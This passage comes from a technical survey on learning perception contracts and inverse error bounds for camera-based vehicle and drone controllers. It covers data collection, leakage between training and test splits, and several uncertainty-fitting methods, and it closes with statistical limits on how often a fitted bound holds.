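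The solver's approximate arithmetic sometimes produced false counterexamples, which the tree already excluded. When the solver returned only false counterexamples, the researchers accepted the tree, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it safe in those cases.

The training data consisted of 24,144 pairs from simulated images, taken by day and at dawn on the same three types of road. Astorga and colleagues divided them into 40 regions of position and heading. They called a region safe if all of LaneNet's readings there were harmless, and unsafe otherwise. In an unsafe region, the contract must include the harmless readings and exclude the harmful ones.

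Some trees used only the errors in the two readings. Others used both true values and both readings, so that the tolerance could change within a region.

| Rule | Speed | Numbers in the tree | Contracts in safe regions | Contracts in unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.8 m/s | Two errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Strict | 2.8 m/s | All four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 m/s | Two errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
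| Relaxed | 2.8 m/s | All four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5–3.0 m/s | Two errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5–3.0 m/s | All four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

Relaxing the rule turned eight unsafe regions into safe ones without any change to LaneNet. It also cut the average search time for a safe region, with two errors in the tree, from 577 seconds to 72. The ten regions that stayed unsafe include states in which the car is near the edge of the road and its camera faces away from the lane. LaneNet often fails there and the controller drives the car off the road, so a contract for such a region describes acceptable readings that LaneNet doesn't reliably produce.

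One of the learned contracts covers cars that are 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and already pointing back towards it. Let $p$ be the distance error in metres and $q$ the heading error in radians, both positive when they make the controller steer further left, away from the centre. If $p + q$ is below 0.163, the tree accepts any reading with $q$ below 0.132, which is 7.6°. If $p + q$ is between 0.163 and 0.415, the reading has to pass a further test, and above that range the tree rejects it. In the first case the tree has no lower limit on $p$ or $q$, so it accepts errors of any size that steer the car towards the centre, which a ball can't express.

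For a direct comparison, Astorga and colleagues ran Hsieh and colleagues' method on the same task, with the relaxed rule and a constant speed. They trained both methods on one road and tested them on three. The figures for the trees cover only those that use two errors.

| | Balls | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5.3 s | 93.7 s |
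| Harmless training readings included, safe regions | 94.7% | 100% |
| Harmless training readings included, unsafe regions | 50.9% | 100% |
| Test readings classified correctly, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Test readings classified correctly, unsafe regions | 56.8% | 96.4% |

The two rows on training readings favour the trees because trees, unlike balls, have to include every harmless reading. On the test readings, which are a fairer measure, the balls do nearly as well as the trees in safe regions and take about a twentieth of the time. The trees are worth the extra time in unsafe regions, where the worst ball classified no test reading correctly.

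Uniformly sampled test images may not resemble those a car encounters while driving, so the researchers also recorded 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. On these drives, the two-error trees for the relaxed rule classified 99.9% of readings correctly in safe regions but only 79.6% in unsafe ones. Trees using all four numbers classified 88.6% correctly in unsafe regions.

A reading can violate a contract even when the car stays safe on the test road. In one image, the car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road and drifting towards the middle lane. LaneNet finds only two lanes, so the controller doesn't steer back to the right. The car still obeys the rule at low speed, but not at higher speeds. A slow test that tracked only the car's position would miss the problem, but a contract learned for the whole range of speeds excludes the reading.

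### Removing the conditions that break the contract

Both methods take the range of environment conditions as given. If LaneNet fails at dawn, the contract covers fewer of its readings, but neither method identifies dawn as the cause. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order. Its method first fits a contract wide enough to cover a chosen share of the readings, then checks whether the contract is safe. If it isn't, the method removes the environment conditions that cause the largest errors.

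Their algorithm, DaRePC, starts from one nominal condition in which the system is known to work. It fits the average reading by regression, as Hsieh and colleagues do, and then fits a radius that varies with the state so that, for example, 90% of readings lie inside. Next it computes every state that the vehicle could reach if each reading were anywhere inside the contract. There are three possible outcomes:

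- If all the reachable states meet the safety requirement, the algorithm stops and returns the contract with the range of conditions it covers.
- If at some moment all the reachable states violate the requirement, it returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
- If only some of them violate it, the algorithm splits the set of starting states in two, removes the conditions with the largest errors, fits a new contract and tries again.

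Li and colleagues prove that this loop always ends if the contract converges on the module's actual behaviour as the range of conditions shrinks towards the nominal condition, and the system isn't exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

The test case for the algorithm was a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts these points into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it descends, or abort the landing. The tests varied the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is nominal, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway from −6° to 34°.

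After 12 refinements, DaRePC found a range of conditions in which a safe contract contained 92.4% of the readings. It removed most conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch with near-nominal ambient light and the sun at 14° to 23°, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. With the sun at the same angle and ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6, the network worked reliably because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. An engineer who varied one condition at a time from the nominal value could have missed this combination and ruled out dim light altogether.

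Simulated landings supported the result. All 30 landings under the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions violated it. The other two show that the algorithm also removes some harmless conditions. When Li and colleagues allowed the aircraft to start anywhere between 100 and 140 m above the ground, instead of 118 to 122 m, the algorithm returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from those starting states and conditions failed.

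A second test used a drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light. Its perception was so sensitive that the researchers lowered the share of readings the contract had to contain to 70%. After 23 refinements, the contract contained 72.4% of the readings. All 20 flights inside the remaining range of conditions met the requirement, and 19 of the 20 flights outside it did not.

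The safety proof applies only if every reading lies inside the contract, and shares of 92.4% and 72.4% fall well short of that. The simulated runs are encouraging partly because readings along a normal flight conformed more often than the training samples did, at 98.6% for the aircraft and 93.6% for the drone. But 30 successes in 30 landings are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Li and colleagues also note that their results depend on the vehicle meeting the same mix of states and conditions in use as it did in the training data.

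A carmaker could use the range of conditions in which the controller can absorb the error as the operational design domain, the official list of conditions in which a driving system may operate. A limit such as "not with the sun between 14° and 23°" is easy to enforce, because the car can compute the sun's angle from a clock, a compass and a satellite position. Limits on fog or glare off a wet road are harder to enforce, because the car has to detect these conditions with the cameras they impair.

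## Collecting data and fitting a bound on the true state

While driving, the car has to rely on the inverse bound, which maps a reading to the states that could have produced it. Engineers cannot derive this map from theory, so they fit it to records of the perception module's output in cases where they knew the true state.

### What to log and where the truth comes from

Each record needs the reading, the true state and the environment condition, all from the same moment. The car can't look up the condition while driving, but recording it helps identify which weather causes the largest errors. Miao and colleagues also trained their network to predict the condition along with the state, because this made training more accurate, and discarded the condition prediction at runtime.

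Images and position measurements need to be matched carefully in time. A car on a motorway at 30 m/s, pointing 2° away from the lane's direction, moves sideways at about 1 m/s. If the log pairs each image with a position measured 0.1 s later, the delay introduces an apparent perception error of about 10 cm.

The easiest way to get the true state is to use a simulator, which computes the exact position of everything in the scene. Miao and colleagues used CARLA, and Hsieh and colleagues used Gazebo. A simulator can also produce fog on demand and put the car half a metre from a kerb without risk. But a bound fitted this way describes the module's errors on rendered images, so an engineer would need a new log from real driving before relying on it on a real road.

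On a real road, a test car can carry a satellite receiver that uses correction signals to find its position within a few centimetres. The engineer compares this position with a surveyed map of the lane lines. The errors of the receiver and the map add up, so if the receiver is accurate to 3 cm and the map to 5 cm, the recorded "truth" can be 8 cm off, and the bound has to be that much wider. Such receivers also work poorly in tunnels and between tall buildings.

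A motion-capture system can use several fixed cameras to track a vehicle indoors. Sun and colleagues used one to follow a quadcopter in a space of 6 by 6 by 3 m. Motion capture is very accurate, but it only works for vehicles that fit in a laboratory.

Someone also has to decide which conditions to include, and Miao and colleagues leave this to domain experts, who name the factors that matter most. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022), drones estimate each other's relative positions from camera images. In simulations at five fog levels, the error bound grew much faster with distance in thicker fog. A log with a single entry for "fog" would mix these levels together. Experts can also miss a factor entirely, and then there is no data on it for fitting the bound.

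### How thin 5,000 records are

Miao and colleagues ran a safe controller for three hours in 20 kinds of weather on a left curve, a right curve and a straight road, and collected 5,000 pairs of readings and true states. If the pairs are spread evenly over the 60 combinations of weather and road, each combination has only about 83, from three minutes of driving.

Hsieh and colleagues tested conformance with at least 300 images per cell. Even on their coarsest grid, which has 40 cells, 83 readings would average about two per cell. Miao and colleagues' scenario also includes a vehicle ahead at varying distances, which would require even more cells.

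Li and colleagues worked out in advance how many samples they needed. They wanted the measured conformance rate to exceed the true one by at most $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. For independent samples and a fixed contract, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\epsilon^2}$$

The bound for the landing aircraft uses $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 0.1\%$, which requires about 34,000 samples, rounded up to 40,000. The bound for the drone uses $\epsilon = 2\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, which requires 5,756. With 83 samples and $\delta = 10\%$, the margin $\epsilon$ is 12 percentage points, so the true rate in one kind of weather could be 83% when the measured rate is 95%.

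### Why a safe driver's log has gaps

The records are also concentrated where they are least useful. A safe controller keeps the car near the lane centre, but the bound matters most near the edge. Suppose the example car starts 1.2 m off centre and gets correct readings. The Stanley rule removes 4.5% of the offset per step, so the car is within 0.6 m of the centre after about 1.5 seconds. It spends less than 1% of a three-minute drive farther out than that. Miao and colleagues collected one pair every 2.2 seconds, and at that rate a drive would yield, on average, less than one record from beyond 0.6 m.

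This is a more serious problem for an inverse bound than for a perception contract. The readings that a module gives at a state $x$ don't depend on how often the log visits $x$, but the likely states behind a reading $y$ do. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is the share of records at state $x$, so the driving style in the log becomes part of the bound.

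The module described earlier outputs zero whenever it finds no lane markings. A safe driver's log of 5,000 records might contain ten from more than 1 m off centre. If the module finds no markings in 5% of frames wherever the car is, on average only 0.5 of those ten records would have a reading of zero. A bound fitted to this log would therefore place the car near the centre whenever the reading is zero. If faulty readings later push the car 1.2 m off centre and the markings disappear, the bound will exclude the car's real position.

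The remedy is to collect data from unusual states on purpose. In a simulator, an engineer can place the car anywhere, and on a test track, a driver can deliberately drive off centre. Sun and colleagues programmed their quadcopter to fly paths that covered diverse positions and speeds.

Placing the vehicle at random doesn't suit every module. Li and colleagues studied a drone with a particle filter, which combines each image with earlier ones, so its accuracy depended on the path the drone had just flown. A drone placed at a random point has no such history, so they sampled along the planned route instead. This gave realistic readings but fewer unusual positions.

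### Splitting the data by drive and by place

Once the log is complete, engineers set part of it aside to test the bound. Picking records at random is simplest, but it makes the test too easy. As *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) points out, two consecutive, nearly identical frames of a driving video can end up on opposite sides of the split, so a network that has memorised one will do well on the other.

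Frames from the same drive are also correlated, so the log contains less independent data than its frame count suggests. How much it contains depends mostly on the number of separate drives.

In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), ten engineers at a carmaker described how this mistake happens. All six who worked directly on data or machine learning had come across it. One had pooled images from several vehicles, then put a random 70% into training and the rest into validation. Another became suspicious when a model did unexpectedly well in situations with little data. They usually advised splitting the data by sequence, time and location. One recommended a permanent test set from completely different places.

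Location matters because a network can learn the specific roads it was trained on. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) examines NAVSIMv1, a widely used benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path, and finds that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh, Rösch and Stiller trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on a split that keeps training and test areas apart, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training.

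The models trained on the separate areas scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale, while a baseline without sensors, which can't recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower. For one model, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some models predicted roads outside the view of every camera if a training drive had been there.

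The perception module can recognise streets it was trained on, although the network that fits an inverse bound can't, because it receives only a few numbers. If engineers fit the bound on those streets, they will record smaller errors than the module makes elsewhere, so they need separate places for training the module, fitting the bound and testing it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the Cityscapes data set as an example of a clean division, because each city belongs to only one part.

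Miao and colleagues trained on 80% of their pairs and validated on the other 20%. They then measured conformance on scenarios outside the training data, which is a harder test than testing on a random fifth of the same log.

### Searching for failures

Even a varied log can miss the worst cases if they are rare. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, look for them with a search that alternates between designing a controller and trying to make it fail:

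1. Choose controller settings that are safe according to the current model of the perception error. At the start, the model assumes almost perfect perception.
2. Run this controller with the real perception module in a simulator, and search for a run that breaks the safety requirement. An optimiser picks each new scenario using the results of the previous ones.
3. Add the failed runs to the data and group similar records into clusters. For each cluster, draw the smallest box around its true states, and fit a straight-line upper and lower limit to the readings inside it.
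4. Repeat with the new error model until the search finds no more failures within a fixed number of attempts.

The first test was lane keeping on a straight road at 15 to 25 km/h. The car started up to 0.4 m from the lane centre and had to stay within 1 m of it. The steering command was a weighted sum of the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre. The car used camera images to estimate the distance. It got its heading from a compass, a map and a satellite position, which the error model treated as accurate.

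The initial controller gave the distance 1.6 times as much weight as the heading. The search found failed runs of a kind that had not appeared in uniformly random simulations. These runs showed that the distance error was small near the lane centre and unpredictably large elsewhere. After a couple of rounds and only 11 failed runs, the ratio had dropped to 0.16, and the search found no more failures. The final controller relied mostly on the heading, which was the more reliable measurement.

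In the second test, a neural network estimated the distance to traffic cones that warned of a broken-down car. The controller had to stop the car before the cones without braking so early that the car behind would hit it. At first, the controller used distance estimates up to 25 m. The search found cases in which the estimate was below 25 m but the cones were much farther away, so the car braked too soon. In the next round, all the failures involved a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the cones. The final controller used only estimates below 16.5 m.

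An expert could easily leave the colour of a parked car off the list of factors, but this search found it using 40 counterexamples. This was possible only because the simulator could vary the colour, and the search cannot find a factor that is missing from the simulator.

A weakness of Ghosh and colleagues' error model is that it assumes perception is perfect outside the boxes, where the search found no failures. They acknowledge that finding no failures doesn't prove safety. The failures also depend on the controller under test, since a different controller takes the car to different places.

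Engineers can add the counterexamples to the data used to fit an inverse bound, but this changes $p(x)$ again. If a tenth of the log is deliberately chosen failures, the measured miss rate no longer matches the rate on ordinary drives. The counterexamples therefore belong in the fitting data, and the test set should have a realistic mix of cases.

### Fitting an ellipsoid

With the data in place, the next step is to fit a function that returns a set. Sun and colleagues use a neural network whose output is an ellipsoid, which is an interval in one dimension, an ellipse in two, and a stretched or flattened ball in three. An ellipsoid with centre $c$ and shape matrix $C$ is the set

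$$\{x : \lVert C(x - c) \rVert \leq 1\}$$

In one dimension, $C$ is a single number and the interval extends $1/|C|$ to either side of $c$, so a larger $|C|$ means a smaller set. The network takes in the reading and any other data the vehicle has about its own motion, and outputs $c$ and $C$. In three dimensions, it outputs twelve numbers, three for the centre and nine for the matrix.

The network sets the centre of the bound, so it can correct a bias. If a module always places the car 0.3 m too far to the right, the network learns to put the centre 0.3 m to the left of the reading. The width then has to cover only the errors that vary.

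For each training record, let $r = \lVert C(x - c) \rVert$, where $x$ is the true value. The truth is inside the ellipsoid if $r$ is at most 1. Ideally, training would minimise the number of misses, but a count doesn't change when the network's weights change slightly, so it gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Sun and colleagues replace it with the hinge loss:

$$\ell(r) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r - 1}{\alpha} + 1\right\}$$

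The loss is zero when the true state is well inside the ellipsoid, rises to 1 at the surface and keeps growing outside. The constant $\alpha$ sets the width of the margin. For example, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and an interval that extends 0.3 m to either side of its centre, the loss is 0 for a true value 0.20 m from the centre, 0.5 at 0.27 m, which is still inside the interval, and 2 at 0.36 m.

On its own, this loss would lead to enormous ellipsoids that never miss and are of no use to a controller. Sun and colleagues therefore add a penalty for volume, so that training minimises

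$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(r_i)\ -\ \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \det\left(C_i^\top C_i\right)$$

The second term grows with the logarithm of the volume, so doubling the volume increases it by the same amount whether the ellipsoid is large or small. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty on volume relative to the penalty on misses.

A short calculation shows how $\lambda$ limits the miss rate. Take the one-dimensional case and suppose that training has reached a minimum. Now widen every interval by 1%. The volume penalty rises by $0.01 \times 2\lambda$. At the same time, every $r$ falls by 1%, which lowers the loss of each record outside the zero-loss zone by $0.01 \times r/\alpha$. At a minimum these two changes must cancel:

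$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r_i > 1 - \alpha} r_i = 2\lambda\alpha$$

Every miss has an $r$ greater than 1 and is part of this sum, so the share of misses can't exceed $2\lambda\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, at most 2% of the training records are misses. In three dimensions the limit is $6\lambda\alpha$. Both limits apply only to the training data, and the miss rate on new drives can be higher.

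### The quadcopter test

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. The pad carried a printed marker similar to a QR code, and standard software calculated the marker's position from each image. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-capture system were not synchronised, so when the quadcopter moved, the software combined an old image with a newer position.

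They collected 5,000 samples and trained a small network with hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons. Its inputs included the quadcopter's speed, which helps it predict errors caused by delay. A car could likewise supply its speed and rate of turn, which it measures without the camera. The network took only about 3 milliseconds per query on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

For the test, a pilot flew the quadcopter by hand until it had made about 300 measurements of the pad. The researchers then repeated the test without retraining the network, using larger camera buffers that delayed the images.

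| Camera buffer size | Truth outside the ellipsoid |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

The lowest figure, 0.19%, can't be the share of misses among 300 measurements, because a single miss would already be 0.33%. Either there were more than 500 measurements or the rate was calculated differently. Even with no misses in 300 measurements, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

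The rise to 11.05% is much clearer evidence. Sun and colleagues take it as a sign that the ellipsoids are tight, since very large ones would have covered the error from the extra delay. It also shows that a tight bound leaves little room for added error. At 60 frames per second, four more frames of delay would be about 67 milliseconds. In that time a quadcopter flying at 1 m/s moves 7 cm, enough to miss a landing zone that extends only 5 cm to either side of the pad's centre. The images look the same despite the delay, so nothing in the network's input would show that the bound had become unreliable.

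The quadcopter landed if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box of 10 by 10 by 5 cm. Otherwise, it flew to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs, each with the pad in a different place. A baseline that treated every reading as almost exact succeeded in one run out of ten.

Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, but the difference from the baseline is too large to be due to chance. However, the quadcopter had an advantage over a car because a motion-capture system supplied its own position throughout, so only the pad's position was uncertain.

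### A cloud of estimates from a Bayesian network

Miao and colleagues get their set in a different way. An ordinary neural network has fixed weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and it gives one answer for each input. In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution with a mean and a spread. To use the network, the computer draws a value for every weight and calculates an answer, then draws new values and calculates another. After $N$ draws, a reading $y$ has produced a cloud of $N$ estimates of the true state:

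$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_N\}$$

The cloud is wide when many different weights fit the training data about equally well, because the estimates then differ, and narrow when few weights do.

The input consists of the heading error, the cross-track error and the distance to the vehicle ahead, all as the perception module reports them. Three hidden layers follow, with 32, 128 and 16 neurons. Training ran for 3,000 passes through the data, and Miao and colleagues chose the layer sizes and other settings by trial and error. It minimises

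$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(y_i),\ (x_i, e_i)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta),\ p(\theta_0)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the network's estimates are from the true state and condition. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of the weights, $p(\theta)$, differs from the prior, $p(\theta_0)$, a bell curve around zero chosen before training. This term discourages overfitting, which is a real risk because the hidden layers alone have more than 6,400 weights and the training set has only 4,000 pairs. Miao and colleagues subtract this term in their printed formula but say in the text that they add it. Adding it is correct, because subtracting it would favor weight distributions further from the prior.

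The cloud makes sense as a bound only if it stands for a region, because a finite set of points would almost never include the exact true cross-track error. If the estimates are 0.31, 0.35 and 0.42 m and the car is really 0.38 m off centre, no point matches, but the range from 0.31 to 0.42 m contains the true value. Miao and colleagues draw the cloud as a shaded band in their plots, which suggests the range from the lowest estimate to the highest. With several quantities, the region could be a box made up of the separate ranges, or the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The box is larger and more conservative because its corners combine extreme values that may never have occurred together.

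The range also depends on the number of draws. Suppose the truth behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the $N$ estimates. If we put all $N + 1$ values in order, the truth is equally likely to be in any position, and it lies outside the range only if it comes first or last. The probability of a miss is therefore

$$\frac{2}{N + 1}$$

This is 9.5% for 20 draws and 2% for 100. The number of draws therefore affects the width of the bound, as $\lambda$ does for the ellipsoid. But extra draws help very little if the cloud is in the wrong place or much too narrow.

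On scenarios outside the training data, the cloud contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. At ten readings a second, the remaining 8.8% would come to about 53 readings a minute. Miao and colleagues say such misses caused the failures that their correction didn't prevent. The average doesn't show where the misses occur. If ten kinds of weather were equally common, the cloud could miss the true state 8.8% of the time in each, or 88% of the time in one and never in the other nine.

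Another problem is that the cloud's width reflects uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as the amount of data grows even though the scatter in the module's errors does not. Suppose a reading of zero can come from any position within 1 m of the centre. If training minimises squared error, the best single estimate for that reading is zero. With a very large log, nearly every draw of the weights would give an estimate close to zero, and the cloud would shrink to a point while the car could still be anywhere in a band 2 m wide. The 91.2% result indicates that this hadn't happened with 4,000 training pairs. With much more data, the network would also need to estimate the scatter directly.

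### Quantile regression and ensembles

Quantile regression estimates the scatter without assuming a particular shape for it. Instead of predicting the average true value for a reading, it predicts a limit that a chosen share $\tau$ of true values stay below. It does this with the pinball loss, which charges different prices for errors in the two directions. If $q$ is the predicted limit and $x$ is the true value, the loss is

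$$\ell_\tau(x, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(x - q) & \text{if } x \geq q \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - x) & \text{if } x < q \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the loss penalizes a limit that is 10 cm too low 19 times as heavily as one that is 10 cm too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when 95% of the true values fall below the limit. Adding a second limit with $\tau = 0.05$ gives an interval that contains 90% of the true values. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) describes a version in which a single network outputs both limits.

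The two limits are independent, so the interval can be lopsided. If a module never places the car too far left but often places it up to 0.3 m too far right, the interval extends only to the left of the reading. The drawback is that each interval covers only one quantity. If the intervals for distance and heading each miss 5% of cases, at least one of them can miss in up to 10% of cases.

Li and colleagues used the same loss in the direction from state to reading, to fit the radius of their contracts.

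An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In the version that Gustafsson and colleagues describe, each network $i$ outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, which is the square of the expected scatter. The ensemble's mean $\hat\mu$ is the average of the $M$ individual means, and its variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[(\hat\mu - \mu_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2\right]$$

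The combined variance is the sum of two parts. The first measures how much the networks' estimates disagree, and the second is the average error variance the networks predict. Suppose two networks estimate the cross-track error at 0.2 and 0.4 m, each with a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 m. The combined mean is 0.3 m and the combined standard deviation is 0.14 m, so a 90% interval extends 0.23 m to either side of the mean. The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for a detector that is usually accurate but sometimes locks on to a shadow.

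| Method | Data needed | Tightness | Readings far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid network | 5,000 samples for one indoor task | Depends on $\lambda$; symmetric about its own centre | Nothing in training makes it widen |
| Bayesian network | 4,000 training pairs, plus a prior | Depends on the number of draws; may become too narrow as data grow | Can widen |
| Quantile regression | Enough records beyond each limit | Can be lopsided; treats each quantity separately | Nothing in training makes it widen |
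| Ensemble | Same data as one network, with several times the training | Assumes a bell curve | Widens where the networks disagree |

The table gives the sample sizes researchers used, neither of which is a tested minimum. Quantile regression depends especially on the rare records near its limits. Among 83 records for one kind of weather and road, only about four would lie above a 95% limit, and on average less than one would lie above a 99% limit. The ellipsoid method also needs these rare records, because the ellipsoid's size depends on the records near or beyond its surface. An ensemble can calculate a 99% limit from the same 83 records, but only by assuming that the bell curve is accurate where there is almost no data to check it.

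### When new cases differ from the log

No study has compared these four methods on lane keeping, but two broader comparisons suggest that the choice of method matters less than how closely the logged data match conditions on the road. Gustafsson and colleagues tested ten methods, including quantile regression and ensembles, on estimating a number from an image. All ten were well calibrated when the test images resembled the training images, but became highly overconfident on many of the data sets where the images differed.

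*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested twelve methods on seven engineering data sets. One task was to predict the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. For the eleven methods that always give an interval, average coverage far from the training data fell to between 40% and 75%, and there was no systematic difference in how the methods ranked.

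The methods failed in different ways. Those based on decision trees kept the same interval width beyond the training range. Gaussian processes, which predict from similar past cases, sometimes reached full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of possible values. For a 4 m lane, that would be an interval of 8 m. Ensembles gave wider intervals to cases with larger errors, but the intervals were still too narrow, so an ensemble's spread might be more useful as a warning than as a bound.

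An inverse bound is also limited because its only input is the reading. If fog produces a reading of 3 m in a lane where the log never went beyond 1 m, a Bayesian network or an ensemble may widen its set. But if fog shifts a reading from 0.5 to 0.2 m, the network returns the same set as for a reading of 0.2 m in clear weather. The delayed camera images in the quadcopter test were a change of this kind. No fitting method can distinguish the two cases from the reading alone, so the log has to include the condition. The set for 0.2 m is then wide enough for fog, even when the sky is clear.

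Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, make the bound wider wherever records are scarce. They take the largest error among the nearby records and add an allowance for the gaps between them:

$$\text{error} \leq \max_{\text{nearby } i} \epsilon_i + L\,R$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the error in record $i$, $R$ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest record, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which the error can change between states. Suppose the error changes by at most 0.5 m for each metre the car moves sideways. If records are 10 cm apart, every state is within 5 cm of a record and the allowance is 2.5 cm, which rises to 25 cm if records are a metre apart.

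The method depends on knowing $L$, which engineers have to estimate from the same data. A lane detector may have no usable $L$. When the detector in the earlier three-lane example loses a line, the cross-track reading jumps by 2 m although the car has hardly moved, and an $L$ large enough to allow for this jump would make the bound wider than the lane.

Tuning settings such as $\lambda$ or the number of draws can't make up for missing records either. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on its training data, as an engineer would have to do before a car is sold. The improvements carried over to similar and moderately different cases. Far from the training data, how much tuning had helped in validation was almost unrelated to how much it helped in the test (rank correlation 0.04).

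## Attaching a probability to the bound

After fitting a bound, engineers still have to establish how often it will hold. Miao and colleagues found that the cloud contained the true state in 91.2% of their test cases, but a different set of cases would have given a slightly different share. Predicting how often a bound will hold on the road therefore requires a statistical argument as well as a measurement. Every such argument assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones in some specific way.

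### What a held-out test supports

Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier gave the number of samples needed for a chosen margin, also gives the margin for a given number of samples. If a bound holds in a share $\hat p$ of $N$ test cases, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true share $p$ satisfies

$$p \geq \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2N}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and the 300 images per cell that Hsieh and colleagues used, the margin is the 6.2 percentage points mentioned earlier. If 96% of the readings in a cell lie inside the contract, they can be 90% confident that the true share of readings inside it is at least 89.8%. The 90% confidence means that if many teams each drew 300 fresh images and calculated a limit this way, at least nine in ten of the limits would be correct. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

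Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for every measured share, so its lower limit is looser than necessary when almost every case succeeds. If all 300 readings lie inside the contract, that limit is 93.8%. But a module with a true share of $p$ passes all 300 cases with probability $p^{300}$, which is below 10% for any $p$ under 99.2%, so the engineers can claim 99.2% with the same confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this exact calculation to tests with some failures.

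Both calculations require independent cases and a bound that the engineers fixed before the test. If they try twenty settings on the test set and keep the best one, its score is partly due to luck.

Testing many cells at once causes a similar problem. The finest grid in the LaneNet study has 160 cells, and if each limit has a 10% chance of being wrong, 16 of them could be wrong on average. By the union bound, the probability that at least one limit is wrong is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. Allowing each limit only a 0.1/160 chance of being wrong therefore gives 90% confidence in all 160 together, but it widens the margin from 6.2 to 11.1 points.

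### Why training data alone gives too weak a limit

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the miss rate of their ellipsoid network that requires no held-out data. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$,

$$\text{miss rate} \leq \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{1, \ell(r_i)\} + \frac{12L}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{P}{N}} + \epsilon$$

The first term is the average training loss, with each record's loss capped at 1. In the middle term, $P$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, $\alpha$ is the width of the margin in the hinge loss, and $L$ is the maximum rate at which $r$ can change with the parameters.

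If the network has 15 inputs, twelve for the quadcopter's state and three for the reading, it has about 10,900 parameters. That is more than two for each of the 5,000 training records, and the middle term comes to $17.7 \times L/\alpha$. Since a miss rate can't exceed 1, the theorem is informative only if $L/\alpha$ is below 0.056.

Sun and colleagues give neither value, but $L$ appears to be large in the landing task. The quadcopter landed only when the ellipsoid fitted inside a box 10 cm wide, so the ellipsoid extended at most 5 cm sideways from its centre. Some of the network's parameters shift the centre directly. For a point near the side of such an ellipsoid, a 1 cm shift changes $r$ by about 0.2, or 20 per metre. If the network works in metres, $L$ is at least 20. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the middle term is about 1,770, and reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 150 trillion records.

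The theorem gives such a weak limit because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced, including networks that memorise the records. A held-out test evaluates only the trained network, so a few hundred new measurements are enough for a useful limit.

### Coverage per reading and per drive

A limit on the miss rate per reading still isn't a limit per drive. If a bound holds for 91.2% of readings and the misses are independent, it holds for 50 readings in a row with probability

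$$0.912^{50} \approx 0.01$$

At ten readings a second, the car would go five seconds (50 readings) without a miss only about 1% of the time.

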